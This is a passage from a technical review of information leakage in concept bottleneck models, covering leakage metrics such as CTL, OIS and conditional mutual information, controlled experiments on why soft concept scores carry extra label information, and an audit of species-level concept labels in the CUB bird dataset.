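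Dividing by H(Y) makes CTL hard to compare across datasets, because one extra bit of label information raises a concept's CTL by 1 when the label has two equally frequent values but by far less when it has 200, as with the bird species. CTL is most informative for comparing models on the same data, which is how Parisini and colleagues use it. By their criterion, one model leaks more than another if either CTL or ICL is clearly higher and the other is higher or about the same. If the two scores differ in opposite directions, the criterion does not rank the models.

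### The impurity scores

Mahinpei and colleagues had measured leakage by testing how well a score for one concept predicted another, independent concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues extended this test to concepts that are themselves related. Their Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) relies on small neural networks, each of which predicts the true value of concept j from the learned representation of concept i. The AUCs of these networks form a table π(Ĉ,C) with a row and a column for each of the k concepts. A second table, π(C,C), contains the AUCs obtained from the true concepts. The score is the distance between the two tables:

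OIS = (2/k) ‖π(Ĉ,C) − π(C,C)‖_F

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the factor 2/k keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, each score predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.875, while the true concepts predict each other at chance level (0.5). The OIS is therefore 0.53.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores, none of which reveals much alone. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is meant to detect this. For each true concept, the learned concepts whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold β form its niche, and a classifier predicts the true concept from the scores outside the niche. The NIS is the average AUC of these predictions over all true concepts and over values of β from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the predictions are about as good as chance, and a value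 near 1 means that they are almost perfect.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on hard CBMs, whose encoders learn only from concept annotations and pass on rounded values. They regard these models as free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero, whether or not the true concepts were closely related. The OIS was above zero on every dataset and comparable to its values for the leaking models in the matched pairs. It also varied so much between evaluations of the same model that it often failed to distinguish the models in a pair. Part of this variation arises because the OIS requires a new network for every ordered pair of concepts, or 12,432 networks for the 112 bird concepts.

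The first problem arises partly from the definition of the OIS, which counts missing information as well as extra information, so ordinary concept errors raise the score. If a hard model predicts each of five independent concepts with an AUC of 0.9 and leaks nothing, its OIS is still about 0.09.

The NIS was also very high for hard models. A model whose scores reveal nothing outside the niche gets about 0.5, so a value above zero is expected. But unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so related concepts can raise it in a model with no leakage. More seriously, Parisini and colleagues found that the NIS appeared to fall as leakage increased.

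Rounding alone does not guarantee a CTL of zero. If the rounded prediction for the first concept in the example equalled the label, it would be right 75% of the time and its CTL would be 0.616, the maximum. Hard models avoid this when their encoders learn the concepts well and receive no signal from the label.

### Agreement with the intervention score

Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with different values of λ and correlated each leakage measure with S_int. They used three synthetic datasets, each at low and high levels of dependence between concepts, and two datasets of photographs, CUB and HAM10K. HAM10K contains skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and a benign-or-malignant label. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure rises in exact proportion to the intervention loss.

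| Dataset | Dependence between concepts | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | High | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | Low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | High | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | Low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | High | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | Not varied | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | Not varied | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

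The correlation with CTL was statistically significant in all eight settings, although only barely for TabularToy with high dependence (p = 0.049). The correlation with ICL was significant in five settings, and the correlation with the OIS in three. CTL was the best predictor in every setting except 3dshapes with low dependence, where ICL did slightly better.

Based on the squares of these correlations, CTL accounts for between about 24% (HAM10K) and 71% (3dshapes) of the variation in intervention loss. That is enough to support CTL as a general indicator, but not to predict how a particular skin-lesion model will respond to corrections. Some disagreement between CTL and S_int is expected, because S_int misses leakage that does not disturb the label predictor.

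On all three synthetic datasets, CTL agreed less with intervention loss when the concepts were more closely related. The ceiling may be part of the reason. When concepts are related, each reveals more about the label, so CTL can vary less between models. Parisini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Extra information beyond all the true concepts

CTL compares concepts one at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what all the predicted concepts together reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true ones:

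I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. They first calibrate the probabilities so that each classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. They then estimate each entropy as the corresponding classifier's average log loss, where the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label.

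The measure was tested on synthetic data in which the leakage could be controlled. Some input features determined the true concepts, and others affected only the simulated concept scores and the label. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimates fell accordingly in nearly all configurations. Of the classifiers tested, XGBoost, an implementation of gradient-boosted trees, gave the most stable results. Random forests often produced negative estimates, especially with noisy or scarce data, although mutual information can never be negative.

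The leakage estimate can be negative because an imperfect classifier's log loss overestimates the corresponding entropy. Errors in the classifier that receives only true concepts make leakage look larger, while errors in the other classifier make it look smaller. Makonnen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on jointly trained soft CBMs, where the estimate fell as λ increased, but all of their data were synthetic.

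The measure can disagree completely with CTL. The table below gives exact values for three constructed cases. In each case, two annotated concepts are independent, each is present half the time, and their scores always round to the correct value.

| What the label is and what the scores reveal | CTL | ICL | OIS | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is 1 if either concept is present, and both scores reveal it | 0.616 | 0.667 | 0.53 | 0 bits |
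| The label is a third, unannotated property, and the first score reveals it | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The label is the XOR of two unannotated properties, and each score reveals one of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the first case, the true concepts determine the label, so the scores can't add any information about it and I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero. A user who reads the first score as the probability of the first concept is still misled. In the second case, the OIS is zero because it tests only for information about annotated concepts. In the third, neither score alone reveals anything about the label, so CTL misses the leak even though the two scores together predict the label perfectly. I(Y;Ĉ|C) detects this leak if the classifier learns to combine the scores.

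CTL is therefore better suited to checking whether an individual score measures the concept it is named after, and I(Y;Ĉ|C) to checking whether the bottleneck as a whole contains label information that the annotations lack. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing I(Y;Ĉ|C) by I(Y;X|C), the most label information that any score computed from the input could add to the annotations. This would express leakage as a fraction of its maximum, which CTL does not do.

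### Tests based on label predictions

Other measures use the accuracy of label predictions instead of estimating information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* defines a score called LEAK, which compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the label. It averages the gaps between them, counting a gap as zero when the true concepts predict better. LEAK starts with the concepts least correlated with the label, because a concept that is irrelevant to the label should not help to predict it.

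Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin introduced Irrelevant Concept Contribution in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They use "leakage" more broadly, for decisions that relevant information does not support. A perfectly clean score for beak colour could count as leakage if beak colour is irrelevant to the decision, even though its CTL would be zero. They found that models can match the best image-classification accuracy on commonly used datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

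*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a model that learns how concepts depend on each other, and checks whether learning these dependencies allows leakage. One test shuffles the concept annotations between images and then retrains the model. The shuffled annotations keep their relationships to each other but contain no information about the image or the label. If the retrained model still predicts labels well, its concept layer must be able to carry information that the annotations do not supply. The test shows how much leakage a design allows, which may be more than occurs in a model trained on correct annotations.

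The second test, much like S_int, compares a normally trained model's accuracy when given its own concept predictions with its accuracy when given the true concepts. The new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. A label-free CBM, which scores concepts with an image-and-text model instead of human annotators, leaked strongly because its label predictor used class information in the continuous scores.

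### A near-zero score without a working bottleneck

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, applied CTL and ICL to four designs on a synthetic task in which models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The concept set contained six specific foot shapes that appeared in training, but 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes that no concept described.

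The designs were a standard CBM, a CEM, a probabilistic CBM that represents concepts as random vectors (ProbCBM), and an energy-based CBM (ECBM). Skirzyński and colleagues also intervened on each model by replacing its concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing other information that the model was using. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the robots that received an intervention.

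| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The ECBM's CTL was close to zero because the model predicts the label directly from the image until someone intervenes, so its concept scores did not have to contain extra label information. Its concepts therefore did not explain its predictions at all, although it would seem the most trustworthy of the four designs by CTL alone. Intervening with its own answers lowered its accuracy because an intervention makes it switch to predicting from the concepts.

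The standard CBM showed the opposite mismatch, with scores that contained some extra label information its label predictor did not rely on, since rounding the scores did not change its accuracy. The leakage values come from a single training run, so small differences between the designs mean little. The ECBM's result, however, follows from how the model works.

A CEM's concept vectors can also contain information that its label predictor barely uses. A probe trained and tested on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell from these vectors whether the feet were pointy or flat at least 99% of the time. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet and tested on those with unfamiliar feet was right only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The vectors therefore contained the information in a form that a model trained on familiar feet could not use reliably.

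Skirzyński and colleagues found that models relied more on leakage when software chose or annotated the concepts. When a language model wrote the concepts, replacing a label-free CBM's concept scores with true values reduced its accuracy by 7.8 points on the robots that received an intervention. Rounding the CBM's own scores instead reduced accuracy by the same amount. The loss therefore came from discarding the detail in the scores, not from the corrected values.

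### CTL in CBM-Bench

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) adopted CTL as the leakage measure in its suite of tests for concept-based models. It compared three hard and three soft designs on CUB and two datasets whose concepts are parts of objects, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset. The soft models consistently had more, particularly on the two part datasets, where many classes share the same few parts.

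PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes. A label predictor given the true concepts classified only about 12% of images correctly, and the hard models reached 9% to 10%. The soft models reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of a network without concepts. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from information that the true concepts do not contain. This is stronger evidence of leakage than a CTL value because it does not depend on estimating mutual information.

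Average CTL can also be misleadingly low in such a case. Suppose the 158 classes were equally frequent, giving the label an entropy of 7.3 bits, and each of the 40 scores carried 0.2 bits of extra information about the label. The CTL would be only 0.03, but the scores together could carry up to 8 bits, enough to identify the class completely.

Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy probably limited leakage in the soft models. The PartImageNet results make this doubtful, because those models predicted 98% to 99% of concept values correctly and still gained about 60 points of task accuracy from other information. The two 3dshapes models are a clearer counterexample, since they had the same perfect concept accuracy but very different intervention losses.

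The suite also combines CTL with two other measures into an "intervention risk". The first, purity, is high when each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. The second is the share of a concept's visual evidence that lies inside the image region where annotators marked the concept. The risk is the sum of CTL, one minus purity and one minus this share. On the three datasets, the last term ranged from about 0.6 to 0.94 in the main analysis, so a difference in CTL of a few hundredths would hardly affect the total. Alshami and colleagues call the sum a heuristic and report its parts separately.

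## Controlled experiments on why concept scores leak

A leakage score can show that a model's concepts contain extra information, but not how it got there. To study the causes, researchers build small tasks in which they know exactly what the true concepts reveal about the label, then change one part of the model or the data at a time.

### How a continuous score carries the input

Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset of points on a plane. The points fall into three groups of 300, and each group has its own concept, so exactly one concept is present for each point. About 60% of the points have the task label 1, and the boundary between the two labels cuts across the groups. The researchers trained a concept predictor without using the task labels, then trained networks to predict the task label from several kinds of input.

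| Input to the label predictor | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, after a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, unbounded | 95.9% |
| The two original numbers | 99.3% |

The unbounded concept predictor assigned only 87.0% of the points to the right group, yet its scores predicted the label much better than the true concept values did.

A network that receives the true concepts can distinguish only three groups of points, so it has to give every point in a group the same label. It learned to output 1 for two groups and 0 for the third, and it mislabeled some points in every group that the label boundary divided. The predicted scores also vary within a group. Because exactly one concept is present, any two scores nearly determine the third, so two are free to vary, as many as there are numbers in the input. The scores were in effect a mildly distorted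 copy of the original plane that preserved the label boundary, so the label predictor could learn the boundary almost as well from the scores as from the original numbers.

A score can leak label information even when there is only one concept. Suppose the input x is spread evenly between −4 and 4, the concept is present when x is above 0, and the label is 1 when x is above 2. A label predictor given only the true concept can be at most 75% accurate, because inputs with the concept are equally likely to have either label. The score 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is present, so it predicts the concept perfectly. But it also rises with x, so a label predictor can be perfectly accurate by checking whether the score exceeds its value at x = 2, which is about 0.88. A score that jumped from 0 to 1 at x = 0 would contain no information beyond the concept.

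The amount of leakage depends on how gradually the scores change, which depends on the network and its training as well as the data. Adding a sigmoid lowered label accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5% because it distorted the plane more and made the boundary harder to learn. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against reading the small drop from 99.3% to 95.9% as a sign that the concepts suit the task. The same concepts would have looked much less suitable with a different output function.

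A better concept predictor does not always prevent leakage, because uncertainty about a concept can be informative about the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a dataset that demonstrates this. The true concepts are uncorrelated with the label, but ambiguous inputs tend to have the label 1. A score near 0.5 is correct for an ambiguous input, but it also helps predict the label.

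### Irrelevant and random concepts

The same mechanism explains the earlier digit experiment, in which soft scores for "four" and "five" helped predict whether other digits were odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most. This component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Its correlation was −0.72 with the "four" score and −0.67 with the "five" score, so both scores partly encoded it.

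They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each new concept recorded which side of a random hyperplane an image fell on, meaning whether a randomly weighted sum of its pixels was below a random threshold. The images showed the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to separate odd from even. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores | Difference |
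|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 points |

With 100 concepts, the soft scores came fairly close to the 99% accuracy that a similar network reached from all 784 pixels. The hard values levelled off at 78%, still far above chance, which Mahinpei and colleagues take as evidence that even hard concepts can encode more than intended. Their design probably exaggerates this effect. All the random weights were between 0 and 1, so each sum mostly measured how much ink an image contained, and a handwritten 0 or 6 usually contains more ink than a 1 or 7. The concepts were therefore related to the label, even though they meant nothing to a person. This doesn't affect the difference in accuracy between soft and hard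 values, which is the leakage.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses random concepts as a worst case in a different test, which removes the concepts that contribute most to the label prediction. Without its top 10% of concepts, a model with purely random concepts was still about 20% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and about 90% accurate on a flower dataset. The test relies on the assumption that a model without leakage would lose accuracy quickly, which is only partly true because a model with many overlapping but leak-free concepts could also lose a tenth of them with little effect.

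In other synthetic data, Makonnen and colleagues found that the number of input features and the number of concepts both strongly influenced leakage.

### Decorrelated concepts

Concept whitening removes correlations between concept scores, which might reduce leakage if scores leak by carrying information about each other. It uses a network layer that makes its output dimensions uncorrelated, then rotates them so that each chosen concept lines up with one dimension.

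Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with the concepts "is 1" and "is 2" and left the concept "is 3" out of training. The trained layer passed the usual checks, including low correlation between dimensions. Yet a small network given the output of any single dimension could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

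Two properties of the method allow this. First, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, u and u² have a correlation of zero, even though u determines u². Second, each dimension of the layer is a map of values across the image, but the usual checks reduce it to one number. The average of a map may reveal one concept while its spatial pattern reveals the others.

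The 95% should be compared with a baseline of about 83%, the accuracy of always answering "absent", since each concept is present in about a sixth of the images. The result also comes from a single run, chosen because both aligned concepts were easy to predict from their own dimensions; in most runs only one was. The test shows what the dimensions contained, but the prediction may have used less, because the network's final layer received one averaged value per map. The final layer's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for the "is 1" dimension and 0.056 for the "is 2" dimension, although the two concepts matter equally to the task.

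Even if the scores were completely independent, a single score could still mix information from several concepts. For example, let a and b be independent fair coin tosses. Then a and a XOR b are also independent, but a XOR b depends on both tosses.

### Weak supervision and expressive scores

Parisini and colleagues examined four possible causes of leakage separately, measuring extra label information with CTL and extra information about other concepts with ICL. They trained jointly optimised CBMs five times in each condition. As a reference, they also trained label predictors on the true concepts alone. With the full concept sets and the original tasks, these predictors were at least 99.9% accurate on all five datasets, so the models in the first two experiments did not need extra information.

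The first experiment varied λ, the weight on the concept loss. Both leakage scores fell as λ rose, but only to a minimum above zero that depended on the dataset and the type of score. Beyond a λ of about 10, the results sometimes got worse. On TabularToy, only three of five models exceeded 90% task accuracy at λ = 10, 20 or 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in the soft models rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues attribute these failures to concept supervision so strong that the model learns the task poorly. This explains the lost accuracy better than the renewed leakage.

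Two facts make it less surprising that the minimum is above zero. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, and sequentially trained scores also leaked in the experiments with the plane and the digits. The concept loss also has little effect on scores that are already nearly right. If a concept is present in two images and the model gives them scores of 0.99 and 0.999, their concept losses differ by only about 0.009, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, a difference that a label predictor can easily use. A larger λ penalizes such differences more but does not rule them out.

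The second experiment compared soft scores with logits for the same two-valued concepts. Logit models had a higher minimum leakage on every dataset, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. With very weak supervision, both types leaked heavily, so the choice hardly mattered.

Parisini and colleagues describe logits as too expressive for a concept that is either present or absent. A logit and its probability determine each other, so they carry the same information. The problem is probably that the label predictor can use differences between large logits more easily than the tiny differences between the corresponding probabilities, so minimising the label loss is more likely to create such differences between logits. Logits may still suit continuous concepts, such as tumour size.

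### Missing concepts and simple label predictors

The other two experiments made the true concepts insufficient, either by removing some of them or by making the task too complex for the label predictor. The table gives the reference accuracy after each change, which was about 100% before.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Accuracy with concepts missing | Accuracy with a label predictor that is too simple |
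|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1 of 3 | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| CUB | 90 of 112 | 83.6% | Not tested |
| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 84.0% | Not tested |

In the dSprites task, the label has eight values. For squares and ellipses, it depends on scale and rotation, and for hearts it depends on horizontal and vertical position. Parisini and colleagues removed the two position concepts. The labels of squares and ellipses, which make up two thirds of the images, remained fully predictable, but a heart could belong to any of four classes. The best possible accuracy without the position concepts is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 75%.

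They trained soft models at low, intermediate and high λ on each of five datasets, and removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations. With a low λ, the models with missing concepts leaked enough to predict the label about as well as models with the complete concept set. With a high λ, task accuracy fell, but the strong supervision still did not generally prevent the leakage. CTL and ICL are averaged over different concepts in the models with and without missing concepts, which weakens the comparison but is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

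Adding a separate unit for the missing information only partly reduces leakage. In their two-out-of-three task, Mahinpei and colleagues compared three bottlenecks: one with a unit for every concept, one with units for only two concepts, and one with those two units plus a third that had no assigned concept. They then tested how well each of the first two units predicted the third concept, which is independent of the concepts assigned to those units.

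| Bottleneck | AUC for the third concept |
|---|---|
| Units for all three concepts | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| Units for two concepts | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| Units for two concepts and a free unit | 0.68 and 0.69 |

The free unit reduced the leak most of the way to the level of the complete bottleneck, whose scores also leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues report that the free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, because its AUC for that concept was 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 between runs. But training does not determine whether high or low values of a free unit mean "present". An AUC near 0 would mean that the unit had learned the concept in reverse, so with such a wide spread, several runs could have learned the concept.

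A gap between hard and soft values can also help people find better concepts. In another constructed example, the only fruit a shop sells are acidic grapefruit and small apples, out of a larger stock of both. Half of the grapefruit and half of the apples sell, so "is grapefruit" and "is apple" are useless for predicting sales. If soft scores for these concepts predict sales well, an expert has reason to look for finer concepts, such as "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple", which would predict sales perfectly.

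The fourth experiment used a linear label predictor, which adds up weighted scores. Such predictors are popular because a person can read the weights. Suppose, however, that the label is the XOR of two concepts. No linear predictor can be right about all four combinations of their true values, but slightly altered scores solve the problem:

| Concepts present | First score | Second score | Sum | Label |
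|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, and the label is 1 exactly when the sum exceeds 1.25. The encoder has done the part of the task the label predictor could not do, so the predictor's readable weights no longer describe how the concepts determine the label.

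Parisini and colleagues added nonlinear terms to the tasks of the three synthetic datasets, then compared leakage on the original and new tasks in soft models that had linear label predictors. They could not do this for the bird and skin-lesion photographs, where a linear predictor is almost perfect. Leakage was higher on the new tasks in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and λ, and a high λ did not generally offset the increase.

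The TabularToy part of this evidence is doubtful. Its altered rule gives the label 1 when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2, which happens when the third concept is present together with at least one of the others. A linear predictor can compute this rule exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ exceeds 2.5. The reference accuracy of 68.7% must therefore have a cause other than the predictor being linear, such as poor training or a difference between the published rule and the one in the code.

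Missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor both lower the reference accuracy and raise leakage. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts before building the model, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible predictor succeeds where the linear one fails, the linear one was too simple. If even very flexible predictors fail, the concept set is incomplete.

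### Leakage in concept embedding models

The label predictor of a CEM receives a vector for each concept. The model computes the concept's probability from two vectors, and only that probability is compared with the concept's annotation during training. As long as the two match, the vectors can contain any other information that helps predict the label, and CEMs were designed to allow this.

Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs with 16-number vectors on all five datasets. They varied λ and the probability that training replaces a predicted concept with its true value, a technique that prepares the model for interventions. They concluded that CEMs leak label information at any setting. When plotted, the vectors for the first concept formed clusters that matched the task label. Models whose vectors shared more information with the label had higher task accuracy, whereas concept accuracy was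 unrelated to task accuracy. They also cite earlier experiments on CUB, in which CEMs kept essentially the same task accuracy after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

Stronger supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept but, unlike in CBMs, also about the other concepts. The CTL and ICL of the concept probabilities still fell, much as they do in a CBM. Someone who checked only the probabilities would therefore conclude that supervision had reduced leakage, even though the label predictor was using vectors that contained more information about other concepts.

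Leakage measurements are less exact for vectors than for single scores. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, because data points are sparse in high dimensions and even the nearest neighbours are far apart. CTL subtracts the information in a true concept, which is one number, from the information in a predicted one. If the predicted concept is a 16-number vector, the two estimates have different biases, so their difference is unreliable. Parisini and colleagues therefore left out the subtraction and compared the vectors of different CEMs. For leakage between concepts, they measured how much information a vector contains about another concept's true value, rather than about that other concept's vector, which reduces the estimate from 32 dimensions to 17.

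Without the subtraction, a high value does not necessarily indicate leakage. If two true concepts are related, a vector that represents its own concept more clearly will also reveal more about the other. The rise in shared information is therefore stronger evidence of leakage on the versions of dSprites and 3dshapes with independent concepts than on the bird images, where many concepts occur together.

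Parisini and colleagues also describe alignment leakage, which comes from practising interventions during training. Each concept has a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, and an intervention passes only the one that is correct for the image to the label predictor. The model can therefore improve its results under intervention by putting more label information into the correct vectors than into the incorrect ones. Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on TabularToy and CUB, especially with strong supervision and frequent practice interventions, but not on the other three datasets. Where it occurs, correcting a concept can improve the prediction because the new vector contains more label information, even if the concept itself contributes little.

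### Training on shuffled concept labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports very different results for different model designs when they are retrained on shuffled concept labels. One design, the latent class CBM, sorts images into hidden groups with typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept also updates the others. Its linear label predictor receives the concepts as zeros and ones.

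Random guessing on CIFAR-100 is 1% accurate. The experiment used 892 concepts written by a language model, with labels from CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text fits an image. The last two columns show models trained on the correct labels, before and after 50 randomly chosen concepts were set to their true values.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Correct labels, after 50 interventions |
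|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

A stochastic CBM, which models the dependence between concepts with a Gaussian distribution, reached 5.0% accuracy with shuffled labels, which indicates a small leak. With shuffled labels on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the latent class and hard models again stayed at or near chance, and the label-free model was almost as accurate as with the correct labels.

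When concept labels are shuffled, the hard and latent class models can do no better than predict each concept's overall frequency for every image, and zeros and ones drawn from those frequencies contain no information about the class. The label-free model, however, lost no accuracy when its concepts were made meaningless. Its concept layer computes continuous scores from the features of a trained image network, and these scores are rescaled to a common spread before they reach the label predictor. Even if the layer learns from meaningless targets, its outputs still vary from image to image, and rescaling magnifies small variations. With 892 such scores, the label predictor can probably recover most of the information in the image network's features, as it could from the random hyperplanes in the digit experiment. Parisini and colleagues had similarly suggested that label-free models leak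 in the same way as sequentially trained CBMs, with the geometry of the vision-language model supplying the extra information.

The experiment switched off the filter that a label-free CBM normally uses to discard concepts its concept layer cannot predict well, because the filter would have removed every shuffled concept. The 65.3% therefore shows what the concept layer can carry without this filter. The experiment also left out an ordinary soft CBM, so it is hard to tell how much of the label-free model's leakage comes from continuous scores in general and how much from its way of obtaining concepts.

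## An audit of bird images whose concept labels are set by species

The concept labels in the shuffled-label experiment contained no information about the class, but in the standard version of CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept labels. A model can therefore score 100% on concepts by recognising the species, without looking for a red wing or a hooked beak. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated how far this explains the high accuracy of CBMs and CEMs on these images.

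### How the birds got their labels

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, taken from Flickr. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and are sorted into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, recorded the attributes for each photograph. Five workers per photograph also marked the positions of 15 body parts, and the dataset uses the median of their answers. Caltech warns on the dataset's website that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the collection on which most image networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

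The attributes are less reliable than the part positions, because each one comes from a single worker with no expertise in birds. For example, some workers might call a species' belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts.

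This is class-level annotation, whereas instance-level annotation records what each photograph shows. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the vote mislabels some birds, because parts can be hidden and males, females and young birds of one species may look different. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the vote as improving overall performance but says it could make models less fair in some cases. Researchers still use these labels, for example in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). The knee x-rays do not have this problem, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept values.

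### What a species lookup can score

Measuring one concept at a time does not reveal the problem, because each yes-or-no concept provides at most one of the 7.64 bits of information in the species label. A concept present in 20 species provides only 0.47 bits. But eight well-chosen concepts could distinguish 200 species, since they have 256 possible combinations. CUB has 112 concepts, and Parisini and colleagues' reference predictor, which received the true values of all of them, identified the species with at least 99.9% accuracy.

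Suppose a network recognises every species perfectly and copies the 112 concept values from a table. Its predicted concepts equal the true ones, so CTL, ICL, the OIS and I(Y;Ĉ|C) are all zero. These measures detect information that the true concepts lack, and here the true concepts already identify the species. Using hard concepts does not prevent this shortcut, because the copied values are already zeros and ones. Independent training does not prevent it either, because the encoder never receives the species labels but learns from concept labels that contain the same information.

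Saralajew and colleagues tested how well a CEM's rounded concept predictions identify the species. For each test photograph, they found the species whose 112 labels had the fewest mismatches with the predictions. The closest species was the correct one 70.5% of the time, and it had only 3.9 mismatches on average.

A lookup would also explain the error rates of less accurate models. Koh and colleagues' joint model misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs and got 3.1% of concept values wrong. A pure lookup would have the same error rates if the wrong species differed from the right one in about 17 of the 112 concepts on average. Koh and colleagues also made a harder dataset, TravelingBirds, in which each species has its own type of background, such as a forest path, and the backgrounds are reassigned for the test. On this dataset, the joint model misidentified the species in 48.2%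 of photographs and got 6.9% of concept values wrong, which a lookup would match if the species differed in 16 concepts on average. The two error rates rose together, as they would in a lookup, but this doesn't prove that the model uses one, because wrong concepts also lead to wrong species.

### How well the labels describe each photograph

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the workers' original annotations of the same 112 concepts. The two agreed on about 82% of values, so they differ on about 20 concepts in a typical photograph. The workers had rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Keeping only the most certain annotations, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%.

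The audit found three sources of disagreement. Some parts are hidden or too small to see, but the class-level label still lists their features. The majority vote removes real variation within a species, such as plumage that only a minority of the photographed birds have. Workers also make mistakes. One recorded body and tail features for a bird with only its head in view. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen a concept that the class-level label marks as absent.

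Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model that follows the evidence in each photograph would match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, and that it could score much higher only by inferring concepts from the species. This conclusion is too strong, because workers' errors cause some of the disagreement. A careful observer who could tell rufous from red might match the class-level labels more often than the workers did. Filtering by certainty does not remove this kind of error, since a worker can be certain and wrong. The argument does hold for hidden parts, because a model that gives the right leg colour when the legs are out of view must be using other evidence.

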